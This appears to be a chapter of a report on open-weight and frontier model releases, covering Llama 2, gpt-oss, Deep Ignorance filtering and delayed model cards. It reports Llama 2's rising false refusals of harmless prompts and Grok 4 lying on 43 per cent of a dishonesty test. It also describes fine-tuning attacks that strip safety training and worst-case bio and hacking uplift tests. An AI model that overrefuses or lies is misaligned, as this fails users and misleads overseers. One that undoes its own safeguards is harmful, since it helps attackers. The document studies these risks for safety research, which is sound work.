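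Meta measured progress by the average number of prompts per tester per hour that drew an answer violating its rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45, or from one violation about every 33 minutes to one about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. An hourly rate reflects the effort an attack takes better than a success rate does, since a patient attacker may not mind failing often.

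The paper gives the rate for only one model, which still produced 0.45 violations per tester per hour. At that rate, 350 testers would find nearly 160 violations in an hour. On average, each new version resisted 90 per cent of the prompts that had worked in the previous round, but Meta had trained the models on data from those rounds, so this is weaker evidence of how they would handle new attacks. The testers wrote some prompts in other languages, but looked only at English answers. Meta also tested whether the models could help people make weapons. It called the findings marginal and said it had dealt with them.

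In a separate evaluation, three raters used a set of safety rules to judge each model's answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Llama 2's chat models broke the rules about as often as the other chatbots, or less often. Touvron and colleagues warned that the rules probably favoured their models.

Meta also checked whether the safety training had made the chat model refuse harmless requests. It trained six versions with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. More safety data made the answers to hostile prompts much safer, while the average helpfulness score stayed level.

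As the safety data increased, the model also refused more harmless prompts, which the average score did not show. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, the share refused rose from 15 to 27 per cent. Asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, the model explained the dangers of cocaine. On ordinary prompts, false refusals rose only to 0.05 per cent. Someone whose work often involves words like "bomb" or "overdose" would have a much worse experience than either the average score or the 0.05 per cent suggests. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to report results by group for much the same reason.

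### Removing the refusals

Researchers soon showed that a user could undo this training cheaply. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 on fine-tuning that cut the largest chat model's refusal rate to about 1 per cent, with no loss on tests of general ability. They did not release the modified model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for the whole Llama 2 series cost around $6 million, about 30,000 times as much.

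Meta's paper described the company's red-teaming at length but, as Lermen and colleagues noted, did not discuss hostile fine-tuning. The rate of 0.45 violations an hour therefore applied only to the chat model as released. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to test the effects of such fine-tuning before publishing weights. OpenAI did so in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss.

Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on common, harmless data, according to research cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A hospital that fine-tunes a chat model to write medical notes would be wise to retest the model's refusals afterwards.

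Closed models are vulnerable too, as other researchers showed when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to get past the safety training of one of its models. But OpenAI could still change that service or close an account.

Meta's acceptable-use policy banned criminal uses, but to enforce it Meta would have to learn that someone had broken the terms, identify them and take legal action. A person running Llama 2 on a private computer sends no record to Meta, and a fraudster who ignores the criminal law is unlikely to obey a licence. The 700-million-user clause is much easier to enforce, because a company of that size has lawyers, a reputation and a product that everyone can see. A model card has even less force than the licence, because it helps people who want to use the model well but anyone else can ignore it.

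Some monitoring is possible when people rent access to an open model from a hosting company. The host knows which model its customers are using, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to detect abuse. This would not detect abuse by people who run the model on their own computers.

### The case for open weights

Meta argued in the Llama 2 paper that openness would make AI better and safer, because many more people could find faults and work on solutions. Some of that work requires the weights. Researchers who want to know how a model arrives at an answer have to examine its internal calculations, which a chat window does not show. They need the model to stay available, but developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and outsiders can then no longer repeat experiments on them. Safety filters can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues mention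 a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model that would produce such speech.

Some research needs more than the weights. For example, researchers trying to trace a model's bias to its source need the training data, which Meta did not release.

Privacy is a more practical benefit. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient or customer records never go to the developer. The model also works without a reliable internet connection.

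Open weights also save others the cost of training. A small company can adapt Llama 2 for its own product without first spending millions of dollars, though it still has to pay for computers to run it. The developer of an open model may be at a disadvantage over time, because it generally cannot learn from users' conversations as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Whoever runs an open model can also decide how it should behave. With a closed model, one company's rules apply to everyone, which matters more as people increasingly get information and communicate through such systems. Speakers of a neglected language can fine-tune an open model themselves instead of waiting for the developer to support their language. About 90 per cent of Llama 2's training data was in English, and no other human language that Meta identified made up more than 0.17 per cent.

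All this could reduce the power of a few large companies. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on AI models, but doubt that openness will do much about the small number of companies that supply the chips. They also think it could make many products less likely to share the same fault, since users can modify open models in different ways. Tse and colleagues warn that many products might instead rely on the same few open models and inherit their flaws. The outcome depends on how many good open models there are and how much users modify them.

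### The case against open weights

The main argument against publishing weights is that the developer cannot take them back. When the risk is uncertain, this is a reason to wait, because a developer that waits can still publish later. However, users go without the benefits in the meantime.

The developer also gives up the monitoring and repairs that a hosted service allows. One skilled person can remove the model's refusals and share the result for people without that skill to use. Users can also strip out hidden marks meant to identify AI-generated text and images.

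Tse and colleagues set out most of these risks in a framework that Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own GLM models. They still see substantial benefits in openness, but want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, because fewer safeguards remain after release.

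They found no substantial evidence that open weights make people more likely to lose control of AI systems, so they left that risk out of their argument. They also think the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest models mostly limits their misuse to people with considerable resources.

Both sides agree about most of these properties but disagree about how much they matter, which depends on what a particular model can do. The case for releasing Llama 2 was fairly strong because the model was well behind GPT-4. It solved 29.9 per cent of the problems on a standard programming test, while GPT-4 solved 67 per cent. Even Lermen and colleagues thought that models at the time had limited potential for misuse, and worried mainly about later ones.

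### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more precise version of this argument. They started from marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing sources already pose. An open model that can explain a dangerous disease adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They divided the assessment into six steps and applied them to automated searches for software flaws.

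| Step | What to work out | Automated searches for software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might cause the harm, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free, and need only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Several layers of security; defenders' own searches; rewards for reporting flaws |
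| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of criminals succeeding this way; closed models are also hard to police, because defenders make the same requests |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences can keep up | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them |

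They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of people made without their consent, so a general verdict on open weights would have been wrong about one of the two threats. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. There were already real victims, and plausible defences seemed hard to implement.

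Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six did not establish that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily mistaken.

The answers go out of date as models improve, so the low estimate from 2024 should not reassure anyone about an open model with hacking skills like GPT-6 Astra's. A new assessment would have to revisit the fourth and sixth steps in particular, including how long defenders can use the best closed models before similar open ones appear.

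The estimated increase in risk also depends on the baseline. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, each looks almost harmless, but together they raise it by 63 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem in their second and third steps by using a world without open models as the baseline. A developer about to publish weights may prefer to compare its model with those people can already download, which will nearly always make the increase look small.

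Even a careful assessment does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the risks against the benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The US government took a similar approach. A 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to study open weights, and NTIA, part of the department, reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting them at the time. It did not rule out later restrictions, and recommended that the government gather evidence about risks and be ready to act if they grew.

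### Meta closes some models and reopens others

Meta continued to publish the weights of its Llama models, then released a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling response. Meta at first offered the model's API only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) observed in April that this made Muse Spark even less open than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

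On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing, according to Fortune (2026), that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States needed open models to compete with Chinese ones. Meta also had a commercial interest in openness. The two senators had noted in 2023 that Meta's chief AI scientist called open models key to the company's commercial success.

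Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta would also open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, but that took until October. On 12 October, Meta first introduced an even more capable model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

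Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised model. The model has 816 billion parameters, nearly twelve times as many as the largest Llama 2, but two high-end desktop computers can run it. This weakens the argument that only people with considerable resources could misuse such a large model, although fine-tuning it takes more computing power than running it.

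Meta again wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, which lets many developers, but not all, use the model for free. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the thresholds in its framework for severe risks. The announcement does not mention any test of whether the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

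It does link to a model card with detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". Meta had published its account of the Llama 2 testing with the weights, but this time people could download the model before they could read the full evaluation.

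## gpt-oss in 2025: testing the worst modification before releasing weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in July that the company needed to do more safety tests before the release.

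If OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights, users could soon remove the models' refusals or train them further in biology. Testing only the version it planned to upload would miss the effects of these changes. OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous versions it could and tested those before deciding whether to release the weights.

### Playing the attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates can be misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above 20 per cent, the approximate expert level.

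The OpenAI researchers call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then fine-tuned the larger model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own best training methods.

OpenAI began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another in cybersecurity. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI released neither version.

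OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a level called High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get without the model, to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the researchers mainly compared their results with o3's. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking a hosted model.

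OpenAI also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how capable the models an attacker could already download were. It did not fine-tune these models.

### Large gains in biology, small ones in hacking

| Test | Task | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long biology questions | Explain stages of creating a biological threat | Below o3 | Above the approximate expert score of 20% |
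| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that normally need laboratory experience | One point above o3 | Above strong individual experts (63%), not above their consensus (80%) |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures | Below o3 | Below strong experts (36.4%) |
| Professional hacking challenges | Break into a vulnerable system | Three points below o3 | No human score |
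| Cyber range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | Both solved nothing unaided | No human score; OpenAI expected a professional to solve every task |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and the browser turned up useful information only 4 per cent of the time. The model usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, mishandling its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these skills, so a small amount of extra training on hacking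 made little difference.

### From the results to the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the reasoning for the release. The fine-tuned versions did no better overall than o3, which was below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss was also below High, even after the fine-tuning.

OpenAI then considered the marginal risk of the release. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, but often only by a small margin. For example, Kimi K2 matched it on tacit knowledge, and DeepSeek R1 was close behind on ProtocolQA. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss clearly beat all three rivals even before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without significantly advancing them.

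The comparison with o3 is weaker than it looks, because o3 was itself close to the threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. In July, OpenAI had also treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model slightly worse than o3 may therefore be only slightly below the level at which OpenAI requires special safeguards, and nobody can impose those safeguards on downloaded weights.

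### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed an early draft and details of its training data to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

Some of the changes affected the measurements. METR (2025) asked for more checks on ProtocolQA because so much depended on it. OpenAI found that an earlier version had overstated the models' performance and reran all of them on a corrected version. It also added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures. It introduced TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures were not available online, so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

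OpenAI turned down a proposal to drop the ProtocolQA test, which a reviewer considered an imperfect guide to real laboratory work. It replied that the test measured something its other tests missed. It also declined to give the models several attempts at every evaluation and pick the best one, because it expected little improvement.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. Their more important disagreement was over METR's request for clear criteria for the High threshold, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement and has internal thresholds for biology, set in advance. It did not share these thresholds, so outsiders could see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but not how far either model was from High.

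The review was also narrow, since recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days and OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

None of the reviewers repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI later said this would have taken too many resources, so it had asked them to examine its methods and results instead. This review was a reasonable use of a few weeks, and it improved the tests. But a reviewer who can only suggest improvements is less likely to discover that a completely different approach would have produced a more dangerous model.

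### How bad the worst case was

Any such test gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and included no newly discovered flaws in real software. They gave the models only basic tools, although other researchers had improved hacking results by letting a model divide the work among several copies of itself. They also did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

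The researchers argue in their defence that few attackers could do better. OpenAI had some of the best training methods in the industry and assembled data that would be hard for a novice to collect. The researchers also tried several other ways to improve the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts could raise the score further. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. Someone searching public software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network probably could not, because the failures would be likely to attract attention.

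The test's assumptions about the attacker also exclude some plausible cases. METR notes that the test did not cover the possibility that a well-funded biology company might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. The test also did not cover attackers studying an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

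Tools also keep improving after a release, but OpenAI's estimate dates from August 2025. Two years later, someone with a better browser or better software for coordinating several copies of the model may get more out of the same weights. The old model will matter less if other developers have released stronger open models by then, because this person will probably use one of those instead. Safety would then depend on how well those developers tested their models.

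OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, which raised the baseline set by existing open models. OpenAI added them to the comparison and cited their strength as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models. The new models had reduced the expected effect of releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss was no less capable than before.

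Comparing a new model with those already available is partly justified, because withholding it protects few people if attackers can already download an equally dangerous one. OpenAI also made the comparison somewhat harder for itself by not applying malicious fine-tuning to rival models, since that would probably have improved their scores. But small increases in risk add up over many releases, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

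OpenAI did apply an absolute limit but did not publish it. When it released gpt-oss, it was already treating one hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as over that limit in biology. In July 2026, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If OpenAI made an open-weight model with similar abilities, it could not reuse its argument for gpt-oss. It would need safeguards that users could not easily remove, or another reason to accept the risk.

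### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the model still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning that knowledge in the first place.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program first searched every document for terms common in texts on biological threats. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two such terms and were kept without further review. In the full version of the filter, a small language model read the rest and decided which ones to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model. They also tried a stricter version that removed every document the word search had flagged, about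 8 per cent of the main training set.

The filtered models knew much less about the target subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On a version of the test that did not show the possible answers together, the models did no better than chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on some 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those defences.

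Ten thousand steps is still not many. The researchers' attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 assuming a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to do 100 steps could probably afford thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 on the relatively harmless datasets and tests used in this study, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much protection this difficulty gives.

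Filtering also has a clear gap, because a model that has never learned a dangerous fact may still be able to use it when a search tool supplies it. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each one. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

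This gap matters less when the attacker could easily find and read the information without the model, and more when the attacker has difficult papers and needs help understanding them. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models, so it cannot show how much help a strong model would give.

Filtering training data seems to work for keeping specialist facts out of a model, but not for preventing general behaviour. Removing toxic text does not reliably stop a model from being toxic, perhaps because such behaviour does not depend on precise knowledge found in only a few documents.

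OpenAI's results from filtering were less encouraging. It had filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The results may differ because O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant material, since a model trained on half the available texts on a subject may still learn most of it.

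### Durable safeguards in 2026

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the success of filtering training data depends heavily on the details. Filtering looks most promising when developers remove whole areas of science or engineering. Hacking is harder to remove because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It is therefore uncertain how much Moonshot AI's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro will hinder someone determined to restore the skill.

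Defences added after training remain weaker. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, according to Casper and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same estimate. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or writing.

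One reason for the difference is that researchers usually design a defence against particular attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks could defeat several defences designed to resist fine-tuning. Some of these attacks involved no fine-tuning, which the designers had not planned for. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many kinds of tampering in one set of tests, so that developers can compare defences under the same conditions.

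As of November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that readily available safeguards still typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make. Durable safeguards can make misuse slower and more expensive, which may be enough to stop people with little skill or money, but developers cannot yet rely on them to make a highly dangerous model safe to publish.

### Whether other developers repeated the test

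Few developers have reported a test like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. For six families, it described some effort to select safer training data. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of the model after hostile modification, and none of the ten families had documentation describing training meant to resist it.

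Some of these models came out before gpt-oss, so their developers could not have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues also stress that a developer may have done tests without publishing them. Even so, the developers of the other nine models published no worst-case estimate for people deciding whether to use or regulate them. More than a year after gpt-oss, Meta did not mention such a test in its announcement of Muse Spark Open either.

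*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, proposes a broader approach, assessing both whether a model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it. The American company, which released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, favours releasing models in stages and helping defenders prepare. It is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

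Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release. Z.AI helped produce their framework, and its own GLM-4.5 was one of the nine models whose documentation had not mentioned such a test.

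## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025: models released before their model cards

Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each released a model without a model card or system card. Google published its card three weeks later and xAI about six weeks later. OpenAI decided that its model, GPT-4.1, did not need one. All three companies had publicly promised to report on their models, but not by any particular date.

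| Model | Public release | First card | Delay | Company's earlier promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 days | White House and Seoul |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | | White House and Seoul |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August | 42 days | Seoul |

### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and several other developers agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. OpenAI reproduced the full text in *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model that was more powerful overall than any already released. The reports were to cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could hold back results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

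Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), the companies would assess a model's risks before deploying it and publicly report its capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They would also explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks. The promises covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones.

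Neither text set a deadline for publication. The White House text refers to adversarial testing of a model's "fitness for deployment", which implies that testing should come before release. But a company could publish the results months after the release and still claim to have kept its commitment.

### Google's "experimental" release

Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet and published benchmark scores in which the model beat its rivals. When Fortune asked about the missing model card on 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

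The next day, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different answer, saying that there was no card because the release was "experimental". She said Google used such releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish the card at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already released the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

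Doshi's explanation also leaves a gap for models that never reach a full launch. Google's index of model cards notes that an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, never moved beyond an experimental release (Google DeepMind, *Model cards*). Under the policy Doshi described, Google would never have to publish a card for such a model, even though the public could use it.

Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, when it relabelled the model a "preview". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages, and TIME counted eight. Google wrote in the card that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the document "meager". He thought either Google had not finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or it had a new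 policy of holding back the results until every user had access. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments.

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the dangerous-capability results. The model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but Google did not yet judge it dangerous. A longer technical report followed in late June.

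Google took even longer to say who had tested the model. The April update mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google waited until August to tell TIME that they included Apollo Research, two other firms and UK AISI, the British government's testing body. UK AISI had received the model only after its release, so its findings could not have affected the decision to launch.

### The letter from British parliamentarians

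Sixty British parliamentarians published an open letter on 29 August accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in the UK, said the group chose Google partly because the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London.

According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they had tested each model. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

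Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI.

The accusation against Google is stronger on outside testing than on the date of the model card. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI accused Google of violating only "the spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, since Google said it had done those tests, but called Google's silence about government testers an explicit violation. The Seoul text asked companies to explain any government involvement in testing, and Google did not do so for five months, even when journalists asked directly. The request about deployment would have done the most to prevent a repeat, because it would have stopped Google from postponing a card by relabeling the release.

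### OpenAI's exemption for GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, at first only for developers. The next day, a spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would not get its own system card (TechCrunch, 2025, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*). That week, OpenAI also released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card. They did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

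Read literally, OpenAI's promises were probably kept. The White House commitment did not apply to GPT-4.1 because the model was not more powerful than every model already released. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public for three weeks. Whether the Seoul commitment applied is less clear, because a company has some freedom to decide which models count as matching the most advanced.

But this exemption is not a good guide to risk. OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as more capable than the older GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, but below the level that would have prevented its release. Kahn and Nolan noted that without a report, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A model with dangerous abilities also remains dangerous after a rival releases a better one. And OpenAI soon added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT because users asked for it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings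 GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*, so it did not remain a specialist tool.

In February, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It published the system card 22 days later, the same delay as Google's.

### Grok 4 and its August card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. In the same week, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler. Users of Grok 4 soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this.

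*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes a dispute over whether xAI had tested the model at all. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. He gave no results, so outsiders could not check his claim.

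xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which AI Lab Watch identifies as the company's first, carries the date 20 August. TIME still reported on 29 August that xAI had published no safety report for the model, so the card either appeared later than its date or attracted little notice.

According to the model card, Grok 4 with its safeguards removed found errors in biological laboratory procedures with 47 per cent accuracy, compared with 38.4 per cent for human experts. On questions about practical problems in virology, two versions of the model scored 60 and 71 per cent, while experts scored 22.1 per cent. xAI wrote that it had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons because of the model's abilities in those fields, but did not say when it had added them. For the six weeks between the release of the model and that of the card, people outside the company did not know that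 Grok 4 beat experts on these tests, or whether it had any such filters.

The results also describe the versions available in August. xAI relied heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to make Grok 4 refuse harmful requests and lie less often. It had changed the system prompt at least once since the launch, so the August results are weak evidence of how the model behaved in July.

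xAI published its safety policy, the Risk Management Framework, at about the same time. AI Lab Watch criticised its limit on dishonesty, which allowed xAI to release a model that lied in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent. Because the limit and the score came out together, readers could not tell whether xAI had chosen the limit before it saw the score.

### How much each card contained

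In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the documents that seven developers had published with their leading models. It counted the pages on ordinary safety tests, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, separately from the pages on severe risks, such as weapons and hacking.

| Model | Total pages | Ordinary safety tests | Severe risks |
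|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), with Sonnet 4 | 122 | 10.5 | 36 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 7 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu, now Z.AI) | 12.5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card found | | |

Anthropic's total also includes 29 pages on whether the model deceives people or pursues goals of its own. The Gemini figures come from the later version of the card, so they favor Google. For three weeks after the release, Gemini's row would have looked like Grok 3's.

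A model card's length is only a rough guide to how informative it is. The Institute rated Google's account of its hacking tests as more detailed than OpenAI's, although Google's whole card was about half as long. Meta's page on severe risks was much less useful because it mentioned tests for weapons and cyberattacks but gave no figures. Meta and Zhipu had both signed the Seoul commitments, so a promise to report did not guarantee a detailed report.

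### Why the date of a card matters

A hospital choosing a model on 1 April 2025 could have read Google's benchmark scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not its safety results. By the time Google published the fuller model card on 28 April, the hospital might already have built the model into its software, and switching would have cost money. Most people do not reconsider a tool they already use because someone publishes a long document about it.

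A model card's publication date is also evidence of when the developer tested the model. A developer that publishes detailed results on the day of release must have run the tests by then. When the results appear weeks later, as they did with both Google and xAI, outsiders have to take the developer's word for when it ran the tests, because a company that ran them only after release could publish an identical card.

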